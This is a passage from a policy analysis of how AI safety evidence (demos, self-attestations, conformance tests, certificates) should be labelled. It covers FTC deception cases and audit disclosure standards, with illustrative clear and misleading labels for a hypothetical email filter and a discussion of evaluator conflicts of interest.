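The United States has no comparable rule for AI labels, but the FTC can act against any company that deceives consumers. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and it matters to their decisions. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

The FTC has applied this law to several claims about AI products, and three of the cases closely match problems with safety evidence:

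- Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools and other buyers. In 2024 the FTC alleged that it had exaggerated how well they detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.
- accessiBe claimed that its AI tool could make any website comply with international accessibility guidelines for disabled users. The FTC alleged in 2025 that this was false, and the company agreed to pay $1 million.
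- Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the company had built it to work on academic writing, and that its accuracy on general text was only 53% in independent testing.

The Workado case shows that a law against deception can cover claims that generalize too far from a narrow result. A detector that does well on academic essays may be useful to a university, but a blogger who relies on the advertised figure would get results little better than chance.

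CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas don't mean that either company has misled anyone.

Deception law is in one respect better suited to misleading safety claims than California's SB 53. SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, while the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead. The FTC looks at the overall impression a statement gives, so a sentence can be deceptive even if every word is true, and small print may not correct that impression. But the law protects consumers in their dealings with sellers, so it would fit a claim that an AI agent is safe for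 handling customer records much better than a sentence in a risk report about how fast AI is accelerating research.

Enforcement is also slow and comes after people have relied on the claim. No experiment seems to have tested whether FTC orders make readers better at judging the claims that remain. The order against TRUSTe did not change the seal's entry standards. When a company disputes what its advertisement implied, the FTC sometimes uses a survey before it acts, in which consumers see the advertisement and say what they think it means. AI developers and certifiers could run the same kind of survey before they publish a label.

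## What would a clear label on an AI safety artifact say?

Several groups have proposed what people who test and audit AI systems should disclose. Their lists are written for specialists and are too long for a label, but they are a good guide to what a short label should include before it is tested on readers.

### What existing proposals ask for

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The scope would include anything the auditors left out, and why. For example, auditors might not test attachments because the specification doesn't cover them or because they ran out of time. Only the second reason suggests that a longer audit would have covered them.

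They want certificates, like individual findings, to lapse when the system changes. Each certificate would define which changes are big enough to matter. After such a change, the certificate would carry a warning or a lower grade until someone had reviewed it. Aviation has a similar rule for organisations that no longer meet the requirements after a change. But AI companies update their systems much more often, and there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a review.

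Marlow's brochure can still show a picture of a certificate that has lapsed. To check whether the certificate was still valid, a buyer would need something like the public tracker that Brundage and colleagues suggest, which would show each company's auditor and latest audit conclusions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting results from benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Developers would report the exact model version, the number of test questions, the uncertainty in the score and the safeguards active during the test. They would also state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and describe any notable disagreement over what the results meant. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer could show it to an outside body, such as a government AI institute, and publish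 that body's statement instead.

STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* web page as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard's main conditions. Evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. They must also disclose potential conflicts of interest.

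The Center for Democracy and Technology's eight factors, from September 2026, are for people who design policies on third-party assessment. They matter before anyone writes a label, because a label can't make up for an assessment that a law has scoped too narrowly.

### Four labels for Marlow's filter

The labels below are illustrations for the four pieces of evidence for version 2.1 of Marlow's filter, and nobody has tested them on readers. Each label compares its form of evidence with the next one up in the conventional ranking, because less informed readers of accountants' reports could tell two levels of assurance apart only when both reports contained a comparison. A well-tested self-attestation can still be stronger evidence than a certificate based on little testing.

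Bold text marks what changed in the misleading versions.

| Demo | Clear label | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Marlow | Marlow |
| Criteria | None | **Protection of customer data** |
| Version | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Evidence | One run, which Marlow chose | **100% of leaks blocked** |
| Untested | How often the filter misses a leak | **(left out)** |
| Expiry | 3 November 2026, the day of the recording | **(left out)** |
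| Next form up | In a self-attestation, Marlow would commit itself to a stated requirement | **(left out)** |

The 100% is accurate, because the video contains one leak and the filter blocked it.

| Self-attestation | Clear label | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Marlow's own engineers | **Data-protection engineers** |
| Criteria | Six requirements that Marlow wrote | **All six data-protection requirements** |
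| Version | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Evidence | 40,000 simulated conversations in five languages. The filter stopped 96% of leaks, but only 69% of those in attachments | 40,000 simulated conversations in five languages. The filter stopped 96% of leaks **(attachments left out)** |
| Untested | Real conversations and other languages | **(left out)** |
| Expiry | 10 November 2027, or the next version if sooner | **(left out)** |
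| Next form up | A conformance test would use criteria that Marlow didn't write | **(left out)** |

Marlow's original statement had no end date, so the clear label supplies one. The figure for attachments comes from Marlow's internal report.

| Conformance test | Clear label | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A laboratory that Marlow hired | **An outside laboratory** |
| Criteria | The industry specification: stop at least 98% of leaks and at most 2% of harmless emails | **The industry specification** |
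| Version | 2.1 | **(left out)** |
| Evidence | 1,000 English emails. The filter missed 7 of 500 leaks and stopped 6 of 500 harmless emails | **Passed a 1,000-email test** |
| Untested | Attachments, other languages and people trying to evade the filter | **(left out)** |
| Expiry | 17 November 2027, or the next version if sooner | **(left out)** |
| Next form up | For a certificate, an outside body would review this result and confirm that Marlow ships the tested version | **(left out)** |

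"Passed a 1,000-email test" could easily suggest that the filter handled all 1,000 emails correctly, when it got 13 wrong.

| Certificate | Clear label | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A certification body that Marlow paid | **An independent certification body** |
| Criteria | The industry specification | The industry specification |
| Version | 2.1, at default settings, for English email | **Marlow's email filter** |
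| Evidence | The laboratory's 1,000-email test and one visit to Marlow | **Laboratory testing and an on-site inspection** |
| Untested | Attachments, other settings, other languages and people trying to evade the filter | **(left out)** |
| Expiry | 30 November 2027, or the next version if sooner | 30 November 2027 **(second condition left out)** |
| Next form up | A stronger certificate would also cover attachments and attacks by skilled testers | **(left out)** |

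Most of the misleading entries are literally true, so a rule against false statements would catch few of them. Requiring every label to fill in all seven lines would catch most.

### Readers who stop at the headline

Few people may read as far as the seventh line, or even the second. METR opened its autumn study of Anthropic with a summary of the redactions, ahead of any findings. Brinsa reports that the study's main conclusion was about how fast Anthropic's models were improving at "well-specified tasks". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, has a one-sentence summary that leaves out this limit and describes Anthropic as developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. The limit matters because a model can improve quickly at clearly defined tasks and slowly at messy ones.

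METR stated the limit in the finding itself, so better labelling probably wouldn't have prevented the misreading. But a label can make an accurate summary almost as short as a misleading one. "Passed English email test; attachments untested" is six words, short enough for a journalist or a buyer in a hurry to copy whole.

A label that few people read can also be useful if those readers decide for many others. One purchasing officer at a hospital chain might choose the filter for thousands of staff, just as American agencies check cryptography certificates on behalf of people who don't know the certificates exist.

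### Gaps as an excuse

Marlow could print "attachments untested", leave them untested for years, and point to the label when a customer's card number leaks. The wording might even discourage testing, because "attachments untested" looks better than "missed 31% of leaks in attachments", which gives a company that expects a bad result a reason not to test. Readers may also judge the missing result leniently, since people in Pfeuffer's experiments rated unlabelled products about as highly as those with a middling label.

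One answer is to penalize gaps in a label. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Kim and colleagues' scale already gives withheld access the lowest rating. Buyers could likewise ask for a reason for each gap and count an unexplained one as a failure. This would work for a hospital that can take its business elsewhere, but much less well for a small shop with little bargaining power.

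The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A law requiring labels could reduce this risk by stating that disclosing a gap doesn't by itself excuse the maker from liability for it. A court might still hold a shop partly responsible if the shop read the warning and sent customers' records as attachments anyway, which seems fair.

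### Gaming a fixed form

A company can fill in every line of a fixed form correctly and still leave out important information. One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation team simultaneously works for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that METR answered "No" for its autumn study although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The answer was correct, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed the conflict.

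Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR had volunteered more than the question required. A less candid evaluator could have answered only "No". The question is easy to improve. The journal PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months, and a better checklist would also cover job offers and recent consulting.

The evidence line can also be gamed. Marlow could turn 40 conversations into 40,000 by changing the names in them. Leaving an overall grade off the label helps a little because it removes the threshold to aim for, but large numbers would still impress people.

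The best protection is probably to fix the lines of the label and leave the choice of tests open. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to change the scope if they find something unexpected. Companies would promise not to train their models on the test questions, and auditors could plant marked data among the questions to check later whether a company had done so. It is less clear how far to standardise the report, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists how flexible report templates should be among the open questions for evaluators.

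### Small developers and testers

Stricter labelling could also lead some developers to publish nothing. A two-person company that now calls its video a "safety test" would have to relabel it "one run, which we chose", and that label would appear next to a competitor's certificate. If buyers assume that an unlabelled product is average, the company might do better by taking the video down.

Little would be lost if the company withheld the video, which told buyers very little. The loss would be real if the company had run 200 honest trials and published nothing because it was embarrassed by the number. But filling in seven lines costs almost nothing, while Brundage and colleagues put even their lowest level of audit at $300,000 or more. A regulator could also leave demos alone and require labels only when a company uses the evidence to sell to hospitals, banks and other high-risk buyers. Nobody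 seems to have measured how many developers would stop publishing under either rule.

Conditions such as AEF-1's are harder for small testers to meet, because they favour evaluators who already have access to models and computing power. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. If only fully independent work could carry a label, readers might never hear of tests in languages that the large laboratories neglect.

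A more precise checker line would say what each party did. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI institutes, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya running the models. The line "Kenya designed some of the tasks; Singapore and Britain led the testing" would credit Kenya's work without implying that Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

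### Conflicts of interest

A label can disclose that Marlow paid its certifier, but the certifier still has a reason to please Marlow. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about rules that forbid payment from depending on the result. An auditor who is paid regardless of the result may still hope for next year's contract or for continued access.

Disclosure rules can also leave room for ties that would worry many readers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. (The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.)

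In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) goes further and argues that the forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry, through their funders and staff, to count as independent. The checklist does have gaps, but they don't prove that the evaluations are biased. METR, for instance, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found it plausible that the company had crossed a threshold it had publicly said it hadn't reached. But one critical review can't rule out a softer tone elsewhere, and readers can't compare it with what a team without such ties would have written.

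Other fields limit what people with a conflict of interest may do. When American heart associations write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar limit for AI, where experts are scarce. People who recently left an AI company could do a narrow technical task in an audit but not lead the audit.

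The AI Evaluator Forum now asks for more than disclosure when evaluators work inside an AI company. Its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would require that these evaluators keep full editorial control and that their organisations neither belong to an AI developer nor do other significant business with one.

Changing who pays for evaluations would go further. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring the founding members together and provide the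 first money. Assessors would then depend less on any one developer, but their funding would still come from the industry. Until such arrangements exist, the checker line should name who paid for the check and who chose the checker, so that readers can decide how much to discount the result.
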